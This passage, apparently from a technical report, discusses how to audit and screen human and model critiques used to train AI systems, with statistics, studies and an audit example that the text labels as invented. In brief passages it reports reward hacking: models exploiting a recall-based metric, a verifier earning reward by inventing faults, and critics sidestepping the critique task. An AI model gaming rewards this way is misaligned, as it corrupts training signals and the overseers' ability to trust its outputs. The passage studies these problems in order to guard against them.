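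These figures include only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who had reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s altered papers, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to write a fuller review, which the journal never requested. The emergency-medicine experiment fits her account. Most of its 203 reviewers didn't mention most of the paper's errors, yet only 15 recommended accepting it.

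But early stopping can't explain all the unreported errors. In the 2008 experiment, reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it reported that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers who didn't reject the paper had less reason to stop listing its faults, so many of them probably missed this one.

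The developer can reduce the ambiguity by telling critics to list every serious fault and by planting only one error in each answer. If this would take too many answers, the developer can spread the errors over several copies of each answer, as Zubeldia and colleagues did when they divided 12 errors among three copies of each paper.

The journals' results also don't show how well experts in a paper's specific topic would do. The *Annals* sent its migraine paper to nearly everyone on its list of reviewers, not just those who specialised in headaches. An audit should therefore record how well each critic knows the topic.

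Critics may also read more sceptically when they dislike a conclusion. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each read one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the treatment appeared to make a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. An audit that plants errors only in answers with unwelcome conclusions may overestimate how often critics catch errors in other answers.

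### Checking critiques claim by claim

Planted errors can't measure how often critics' claims are true in ordinary work, because that rate depends on the share of answers that are faulty, which the developer chose for the test. Experts should therefore re-review a random sample of critiques from ordinary work in each field, including critiques of good answers.

An auditor first splits each critique into single claims and removes the critic's name. Suppose a critic writes of the file-opening program, "It would accept `/safedir2`. A user could also escape the folder by putting `..` in the path. And there aren't enough comments." The first claim is true. The second is false, because the program calls Python's `abspath`, which resolves `..` before the check. The third is trivial, meaning that it may be true but doesn't affect whether the program works. A single mark for the whole critique would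 hide the false claim, which a refiner might act on.

Two specialists in the exact subject then work separately. Each reads the answer and lists its faults before seeing the critique, so that the critique doesn't influence what they look for. They then mark each of the critique's claims true, false or trivial, and give a reason. Any confirmed fault on either specialist's list that the critique doesn't mention is a missed error. Nobody should mark their own critiques, since OpenAI's contractors tended to rate their own higher than independent raters did.

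Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers into 2,960 single criticisms and had 45 scientists from matching subfields assess them. The scientists first marked whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its importance, and if it was at least marginally important, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

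The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. When Kim and colleagues combined the ratings for correctness, importance and support, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored higher than the best human reviewers. A developer who looked only at the combined score would not have seen that the model also made more incorrect criticisms.

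The scientists spent 469 hours on the task, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, one specialist would need about nine and a half hours to check 60 claims, and having two specialists each check all 60 would double the paid time.

### When specialists disagree

Some disagreements between experts come from the question they are judging. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed doctors' judgements of whether AI answers to medical questions met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Consistent differences between strict and lenient doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors barely changed the rate of disagreement. Replacing an unusually strict specialist would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

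The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Before calling in a third specialist, a developer should check that the first two had enough information and understood the question the same way. This will settle only some cases, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

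Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest changed by no more than one point. The sample may have been very small, since three unchanged scores out of eight would give 37.5%.

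Written criteria didn't fully capture how the experts judged. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each of the nine experts, first using only the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of them. The experts wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have been rationalising their scores, or the method may have made poor use of the text. Either way, worked examples are a sensible supplement to written rules. Giving specialists some claims twice will show how consistent they are.

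Judgements about market potential probably vary more than judgements about whether a line of code is wrong. The model imitated the experts' scores for technical validity much better than their scores for innovativeness, which fits this view. Expert re-reviewers should therefore assess specific claims rather than general quality.

When two specialists disagree about a claim, they should compare their reasons before anyone counts votes, because one may know a fact that the other doesn't. If they still disagree, a third specialist can decide after consulting the relevant documents. Some claims will remain unresolved, and the audit should report them separately. If specialists mark 10 of 60 claims false and leave six unresolved, between 17% and 27% of the claims are false by the specialists' standard.

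### What an imperfect standard can support

Specialists who agree may still be wrong, which distorts the measured precision. Let π be the true share of claims that are right, *a* the chance that specialists accept a right claim, and *b* the chance that they accept a wrong one. The share they accept is

$$q=a\pi+b(1-\pi),$$

so the true share is

$$\pi=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose specialists accept 90% of correct claims and 15% of wrong ones. If they accept 80% of the claims made by a group of critics, about 87% of all the group's claims are correct, so the acceptance rate understates the group's accuracy. If they accept 30%, only 20% are correct, so the acceptance rate overstates it.

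The developer can estimate *a* and *b* by including some critiques already known to be true or false, such as correct descriptions of planted errors and deliberate false alarms. Without such a test, the developer can report that specialists with certain qualifications rejected 20% of the claims, but not that 20% of the claims were false.

Lists of missed errors are also incomplete, but comparing two specialists' lists can show roughly how many faults are missing. Suppose one specialist finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second specialist found half of the faults the first one found. If the second also found half of all the faults, there are about 20, four more than the 16 on the combined lists. This assumes the specialists search independently. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the true total is higher.

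### How large an audit needs to be

Suppose critics catch 40 of 100 planted errors. Their measured recall is 40%, but another 100 errors of the same kind might give a different result. With *n* errors and a measured share *p*, a standard 95% interval runs between

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 40 of 100, this gives about 31 to 50%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the audit grows.

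| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 22 to 61% |
| 20 of 50 | 28 to 54% |
| 40 of 100 | 31 to 50% |
| 160 of 400 | 35 to 45% |

Even if specialists find no false claims in a random sample of 60, the true rate of false claims could be almost 5%. At a rate *p*, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. If specialists recognise only half of false claims, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

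These calculations treat every result as independent, but results from the same critic or the same paper tend to be correlated. In the 2008 journal experiment, for example, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same independent chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The extra spread probably reflects differences in the reviewers' ability, effort and willingness to write long reviews.

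The variance was about twice what independent results would produce. If an AI developer's critics varied as much, 100 planted errors in batches of nine per critic would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval for 40% recall would widen to about 28 to 54%. Using more critics with fewer test answers each gives a better estimate for the group, but judging individual critics requires many answers for each.

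An overall detection rate can also hide poor performance on one type of error. One AI reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on astrophysics papers caught 61% of all planted errors, including 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the misrepresented citations. Someone who saw only the overall rate might trust it to check references.

Dividing 100 planted errors among five fields leaves 20 in each, too few to distinguish a mediocre group of critics from a fairly good one. An interval of about ten points either way would take about 100 errors per field. A developer who can't plant that many could concentrate on the fields where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

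### Why agreement is weak evidence

Measuring how often critics agree costs less than an audit, because nobody has to know the right answer, but it can't reveal shared errors.

Suppose 100 programs include 40 sound ones, 30 with an obvious fault and 30 that misuse a cryptography library. Two critics who have never used the library reject the 30 programs with obvious faults and approve the other 70. They agree on every program but miss half of the faulty ones. A cryptographer who judges all 100 correctly agrees with each critic on only 70. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two critics score 1 with each other and the cryptographer scores 0.44 with either of them, so by this measure the cryptographer looks the least reliable.

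In Litvak's experiment, all eleven AI systems overlooked the same seven deletions. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, but the AI reviewers' criticisms were no more accurate than the best human reviewer's. Human reviewers can raise different points and still be right, because a long paper can have many faults.

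Disagreement about verdicts is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. If two critics give opposite verdicts on 30% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement doesn't limit how often they are wrong, but it is still useful for checking whether critics understand the instructions or whether scorers apply the same rule.

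### An invented audit sheet

All figures in this example are invented. Fifteen programmers critique Python answers in three fields. Each receives ten answers with a planted error and ten correct ones, spread across the fields. Specialists then re-review 60 claims per field from the programmers' ordinary work. The intervals treat the results as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

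The last numerical row applies the break-even rule, using planted-error recall as a stand-in for recall on natural errors. As in the earlier example, 60% of answers are right at first, a valid critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time, and a false alarm spoils a right answer 30% of the time.

| Audit of Group A | General Python | Data analysis | Cryptography | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
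| Planted errors caught | 45 of 60 (75%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |
| 95% interval | 63 to 84% | 42 to 67% | 3 to 26% | 46 to 62% |
| Easier errors caught | 28 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 3 of 15 | 53 of 75 |
| Harder errors caught | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 15 | 28 of 75 |
| Sound answers with a false alarm | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| 95% interval | 5 to 20% | 8 to 26% | 25 to 58% | 13 to 25% |
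| Sampled claims: true | 45 | 36 | 12 | 93 |
| Sampled claims: trivial | 11 | 12 | 15 | 38 |
| Sampled claims: false | 3 | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Sampled claims: unresolved | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Estimated change in right answers per 1,000 | +162 | +105 | −48 | +97 |
| Decision | Keep | Keep; send harder tasks to an expert | Send all tasks to an expert | None; decide by field |

The overall figures suggest that the critics are useful, but in cryptography their critiques would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The cryptography sample is small, and at the favourable ends of both intervals, refinement would instead add about 17 right answers per 1,000. The developer still moves the cryptography work to an expert, because specialists marked 27 of the 60 sampled claims false and only 12 true. The developer will need to audit the critics again when it trains a better model.

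## Screening individual critiques before training

In the invented audit, assigning cryptography to an expert does not remove the programmers' false alarms in the other two fields. To decide which of the programmers' critiques to train on, the developer needs a screen, a test that passes or flags each critique separately. A screen can fail by passing a wrong critique or by flagging a right one.

### Testing the claim

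Developers can test some critiques by running code. If a critique claims that `lst[:3]` takes four numbers, running `len([5, 6, 7, 8, 9][:3])` returns 3, which shows that the claim is wrong. A developer can have a model turn each such critique into a prediction about what code will return, run the code, and flag the critique if the prediction fails.

A successful prediction supports the critic's verdict but not necessarily the diagnosis. The critic of the summing program correctly predicted that it fails on lists with negative numbers, but wrongly blamed its sorting order. The test can't be applied to vague critiques such as "the path check looks fragile", because they make no specific prediction.

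The equivalent for prose is to check it against a source. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a fact-checking model compare each sentence of a summary with the original document. A critic model then commented only on sentences that failed the check. When small Llama 3 models wrote the comments and revisions, 17% of one set of summaries improved and 1% got worse. Without the fact-checker, the critic also had to identify the incorrect sentences, and only 1% of the summaries improved. GPT-4 did about as well without the fact-checker as with it. A separate check may therefore help most when the critic is weak, although the experiment included no human critics.

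This screen can't catch errors that come from its source. The automatic critic that wrongly rejected 107 band-gap figures was applying its database correctly, so its critiques would have passed a check against that database. The screen also can't confirm that an answer omits something important unless the source covers the omitted point.

### Asking a model to judge the critique

Many critiques of expert-level work can't be tested this way, so developers may ask a second model whether a critique is right. Wang and colleagues, who compared models' reasons with human critiques, tried this on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. With so few critiques, Gemini's true accuracy could be about 60 to 84%. GPT-4o mini did much worse than a coin toss, which suggests a consistent bias, such as approving nearly everything.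 Newer models may do better, but developers would have to measure that in each field.

Checking only a critique's verdict is easier, but it may not help. Tang, Li and colleagues (*RealCritic*, 2025) had people grade model critiques from CriticBench, an earlier test that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. The table shows the results.

| Quality, according to people | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
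|---|---|---|
| High | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low | 26.0% | 4.1% |

A screen that kept only critiques with the right verdict would discard 19% of all critiques. Of the rest, 68% would be high-quality, slightly less than the 70% in the unscreened set.

Models that look for faults themselves also make many mistakes. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, assessed 1,131 objections that models had raised to AI agents' work in customer service and data analysis. They fully endorsed 49% of the objections. Another 26% pointed to a faulty step but explained the fault badly, and 25% were false alarms. For one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, 41% of objections were false alarms when it was set to reason briefly and 16% when it was set to reason at length, so longer reasoning may be worth the extra computation. The data scientists reviewed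 only steps that a model had flagged, so the study doesn't measure missed errors.

A critique can also mislead the model that is judging it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using model judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. In 12 of 16 comparisons, training worked best when the judge gave its verdict before writing a critique, and the advantage was clearest for the weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can sway the verdict that follows it. If so, a confident critique from someone else could do the same, and it would be safer to have the judge assess the answer before it sees the critique.

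The same study shows that a more accurate judge isn't always more useful for training. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, yet the models trained with its scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores separated answers that had tied under true-or-false marking. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of three stronger models, and that majority may also be wrong.

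A screen's results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), which concerns aesthetic criticism, GPT-4o preferred two small models' critiques to human ones in 73 to 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 preferred them in only 9 to 12%. Limiting the critiques to 30 to 60 words lowered this rate for every judge, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Taste matters less in technical work, but a judge's preference for length could still let through a long critique that reports a nonexistent error.

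### Comparing with a reference

Judges do better with something to compare. When Wang and colleagues gave the same three models a human critique of the same answers, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The models extracted the main points of both critiques, left out trivial ones, and measured the overlap as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where *P* is the share of the new critique's points that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's points that appear in the new critique. If a critique makes four points and two of them are among the reference's three, *P* is 50%, *R* is 67% and *F*₁ is 57%. The team accepted critiques that scored above 50%. It avoided using *R* alone because models in training learned to exploit it.

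A reference answer can also help. *RAVEL* (2026) reports that giving a model judge a high-quality reference brought its ratings of written work closer to people's ratings than any other aid did.

References can also cause errors. Pisupati and colleagues describe a data-analysis task that asked for average purchase amounts without saying how to round them. The agent gave two decimal places, the reference answer gave 13, and the automatic marking rejected the agent's correct figures. A critique that objected to the rounding would pass a screen based on that reference. If the reference is another lay critique, the screen can also pass critiques that share its misconception and flag expert critiques that contradict it. An expert should therefore write the reference, and one reference per question can be used to screen critiques of many answers.

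### Scoring a critique by its results

A developer can also judge a critique by what it does to the answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question.
2. A critic model writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The first model writes five refinements from each critique.
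4. A judge compares each refinement with the original answer twice, in both orders.
5. The critique's score, called its utility, is the average result of these comparisons.

With *M* refinements, the utility of critique *c* is

$$U(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j,$$

where *s*ⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers refinement *j* to the original, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. If three refinements win, one ties and one loses, the utility is 0.7.

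RCO then trains the critic to write more useful critiques. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that the untrained critic writes critique *c*, training aims for a new probability proportional to

$$p(c)\,e^{U(c)/\beta}.$$

Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1. If two critiques start out equally likely and have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target makes the more useful one about seven times as likely as the other.

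The method worked well on tasks with known answers. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 42% before refinement, 58% after refinement with the untrained critic and 71% with the trained one. On GPQA's specialist science questions, the untrained critic lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 25.5%, and the trained one raised it to 30.1%.

Yu and colleagues also trained critics on a model's direct judgments of which critique was better. People liked these critiques almost as much as RCO's, preferring RCO's in 38% of comparisons and the alternative's in 29.5%. The gap was wider when people compared the refinements, at 47.5% to 27%. One of the alternative critiques advised adding citations to academic studies, and the refiner made things up in response. Readers may well approve of such advice without foreseeing that it could lead a refiner to make things up.

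RCO is designed to train model critics, but a developer could use the same score to flag human critiques with low utility. The score would be unreliable in two situations.

#### The refiner may not need the critique

A strong refiner can improve an answer regardless of what the critic writes. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the refinement to the original, counting each tie as half a win, for a weak refiner and a strong one.

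| Critique | Llama 2 7B refines | Llama 3 70B refines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 87.5% |
| From Llama 2 7B, untrained | 64.2% | 81.5% |
| From Llama 2 7B, after RCO | 70.0% | 92.1% |

The strong refiner did better with no critique than with critiques from the untrained critic. The same was true with all seven untrained critics tested, whose scores ranged from 71 to 86%. Utility alone makes the untrained critic seem helpful, since the refinements made with its critiques beat the originals about four times in five.

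The remedy is to subtract the score obtained without a critique, which turns the untrained critic's 81.5% into a loss of 6 points. Subtraction doesn't change the ranking of critiques of the same answer, because they all share the same baseline, but it can change which critiques pass a fixed threshold. If critiques don't affect the refiner's output, their scores will differ only by chance, and even the ranking will be meaningless.

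Passing a false critique in this way matters mainly if the developer also trains a model to write critiques. The score can also be too low for a correct critique, since a refiner may be unable to carry out a demanding suggestion. An expert's request to redo a statistical analysis could then score lower than a lay critic's request for headings.

Tang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. In their test, a model critiques a solution and writes a corrected one, and its score depends on whether the new answer is right. A model could score well by ignoring the original solution and solving the problem from scratch, so the team adjusted the instructions and added a check to discourage this.

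#### The judge may share the critic's ignorance

Suppose the critic who thought methotrexate was a daily medicine writes a critique that leads to five refinements. Four recommend daily doses, and the fifth keeps the weekly dose and explains it more clearly. A judge who knows the drug would prefer only the fifth to the original, giving the critique a utility of 0.2. A judge who shares the critic's mistake would prefer the other four, so the utility would be 0.8 and the critique would pass the screen because of the refinements that give dangerous advice.

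Tang and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could detect harmful corrections. Half of the solutions were right to begin with. After six models critiqued and corrected them, 85 to 94% were right in school mathematics, but only 27 to 45% were right on the specialist questions in GPQA, where every model did more harm than good. Without the known answers, a judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the models might have approved many of the harmful changes.

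Yu and colleagues repeated RCO with six judges, whose accuracy on a standard test of preferences ranged from 54 to 90%. Training with the least accurate judge produced the critic with the lowest utility, 77.5%, compared with 75.8% before training. The other judges, with accuracies from 70 to 90%, all produced critics with a utility between 82 and 85%. The method appears to tolerate a fair amount of ordinary error. But GPT-4 scored the results, so any misconception it shared with a judge would not have shown up. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when all the judges lack the relevant specialist knowledge.

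### Scoring without a known answer

If there is no reference and no judge the developer trusts, one option is to break the judgement into smaller ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. The team trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching experts' scores. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. As rated by the second model, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

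The two models could then label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the second model checked every report of a fault several times, upholding the report if most checks confirmed it. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no report of a fault was upheld, the proof received full marks. Proofs that met neither condition were sent to an expert or discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, though they give no figure. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on a leading university mathematics competition.

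Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the approach relies on this. This should often hold for human critiques too. A model that would never have thought of `/safedir2` can confirm the problem once somebody points it out. Proofs are especially easy to check, however, because most of what a checker needs is on the page. A medical answer, by contrast, may not contain the facts needed to judge whether a treatment suits a patient with failing kidneys.

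Another approach, called peer prediction, scores a critic by how well their comments help predict another critic's comments on the same answer. A critic who writes the same generic remarks about every answer scores low, because those remarks carry no information about any particular one. But a misconception that both critics share still scores high, and a specialist who points out a fault that nobody else can see scores low.

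### What to do with a doubtful critique

A developer can discard a flagged critique, send it to an expert, keep its verdict but drop its diagnosis, or give it less weight in training.

Dropping the diagnosis makes sense when the critic seems right that something is wrong but not about what. This happens often. Of the 844 objections in *Counsel* that pointed to a faulty step, 34% explained the fault badly. The MulFeRL results give a rough idea of when to do it: a full critique added 3.7 points, a correct verdict alone added 0.7, and a corrupted diagnosis took away 1.3. If *t* is the chance that the diagnosis is right, keeping it is better when

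$$3.7t-1.3(1-t)>0.7,$$

or when *t* is above about 40%. By this measure, a developer should drop a diagnosis only when it is more likely wrong than right, and mild doubt isn't enough.

Lowering an example's weight reduces its influence on training. The weight can be set, for instance, in proportion to the chance that the critique is right. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues criticise standard methods for treating disputed labels the same as unanimous ones, and propose a method that accounts for the disagreement. For expert-level work, weighting by agreement would penalise a lone expert. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable feedback partly to gaps in annotators' knowledge, which suggests basing the weight on a critic's audit results in the relevant field instead.

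#### Cleaning preferences with committees of models

The best evidence about removing or correcting doubtful feedback concerns preferences between two answers, not written critiques. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset, with those of eight scoring models. In 7% of cases, no model agreed with the human choice, and in another 19%, only one to three did.

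Three annotators then re-examined 160 of the choices. Among those that no model had agreed with and most annotators also rejected, 64% were plain labelling mistakes. Other disagreements came from differences in taste, or from pairs in which both answers were bad. Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the choices that every model rejected, removed the group most likely to contain two bad answers, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons.

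*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four collections. The table shows the average score of the trained models' answers, computed with a separate scoring model, and higher scores are better.

| Treatment of doubtful choices | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
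| Remove if most of six models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most of six models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the choices flagged by a committee worked best on every collection, while reversing flagged choices did serious damage on two. Yeh and Li looked at some of the flagged choices and found that many came from vague requests, a problem that reversing the choice can't fix. Others were correct, so reversing them introduced mistakes.

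A false critique can't simply be reversed, because its opposite is rarely useful. The closest equivalent is to write a new one. Removal by a varied committee scored best, but the scores came from a model that may favour the same kinds of answers as the committee. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known right answers, they couldn't measure how many bad choices the methods missed or how many good ones they removed.

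### Screening 1,000 critiques

Suppose a developer has 1,000 critiques, of which 200 are wrong, and a screen that flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 220 critiques, of which 140 are wrong and 80 are right. Of the 780 that pass, 60 are wrong. The table shows the training data that results from each way of handling the flagged critiques. In the row with a weight of 0.36, each flagged critique counts as 0.36 of a critique, because that is the share of flagged critiques that are right.

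| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Discard all 220 | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Give the 220 a weight of 0.36 | 749 | 111 | 12.9% |
| Experts review the 220 without error | 800 | 60 | 7.0% |
| Experts accept 90% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones | 792 | 81 | 9.3% |

Expert review of the flagged critiques mainly recovers the 80 that are right. The 60 wrong critiques that passed the screen stay in the data, and if the experts make mistakes, the data end up slightly less accurate than if every flagged critique had been discarded. At nine and a half minutes per critique, the pace of the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues, the review takes about 35 hours, or 26 minutes for each right critique recovered. Finding the 60 wrong critiques would mean reading all 780 that passed, which takes about 124 hours, or two hours for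 each one found. The experts' time is more useful if they also rewrite the 140 wrong critiques that were flagged, since they have already worked out what is wrong with them.

Whether to discard flagged critiques depends on how often the critics are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 critiques were wrong, the same screen would flag 35 wrong critiques and 95 correct ones. Discarding them would lose almost three correct critiques for every wrong one removed.

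### Shared errors and lone experts

The main objection to screening by models is that it replaces the critics' mistakes with the models' own. If every model in a committee makes the same error, the committee will pass critiques that repeat it and flag those that correct it. Suppose a second model also flags 70% of the wrong critiques. Together, the two models miss only 18 of the 200 wrong critiques if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 60 if their mistakes coincide. Litvak's experiment with eleven AI systems gives reason to expect some overlap.

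Screening can also remove the critiques that a developer most needs. Suppose that 40 of the 800 right critiques concern specialist faults that the models don't detect, and that the screen flags 30 of these along with 50 of the other 760. Discarding the flagged critiques would still lose 10% of the right critiques overall, but three-quarters of the specialist ones.

One reply is that human critics share errors too, and leaving their critiques unscreened does nothing to correct those errors. A model that is accurate about the pharmacology of methotrexate could screen out a mistake about the drug that lay critics share. This is a good reason to screen lay critiques in subjects where models are accurate, but it does little to justify letting a model overrule a specialist.

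Screening can also flag critiques for human review instead of deleting them. Yeh and colleagues recommend that annotators recheck their choices when every model's judgment differs from theirs, and that more annotators review cases where the models' judgments are split. For critiques, an expert in the subject should do the recheck, because the same lay critics would probably repeat the original mistake. This keeps a lone expert's critique from being deleted for differing from the models' judgments, but it can't catch a wrong critique that every model rates as correct.

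Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, and a developer can measure what remains with a test set. The set should include critiques that specialists have confirmed but most other critics missed, as well as false critiques that lay critics commonly write. If the screen flags many of the confirmed critiques in a field, an expert should review anything in that field before it is discarded.
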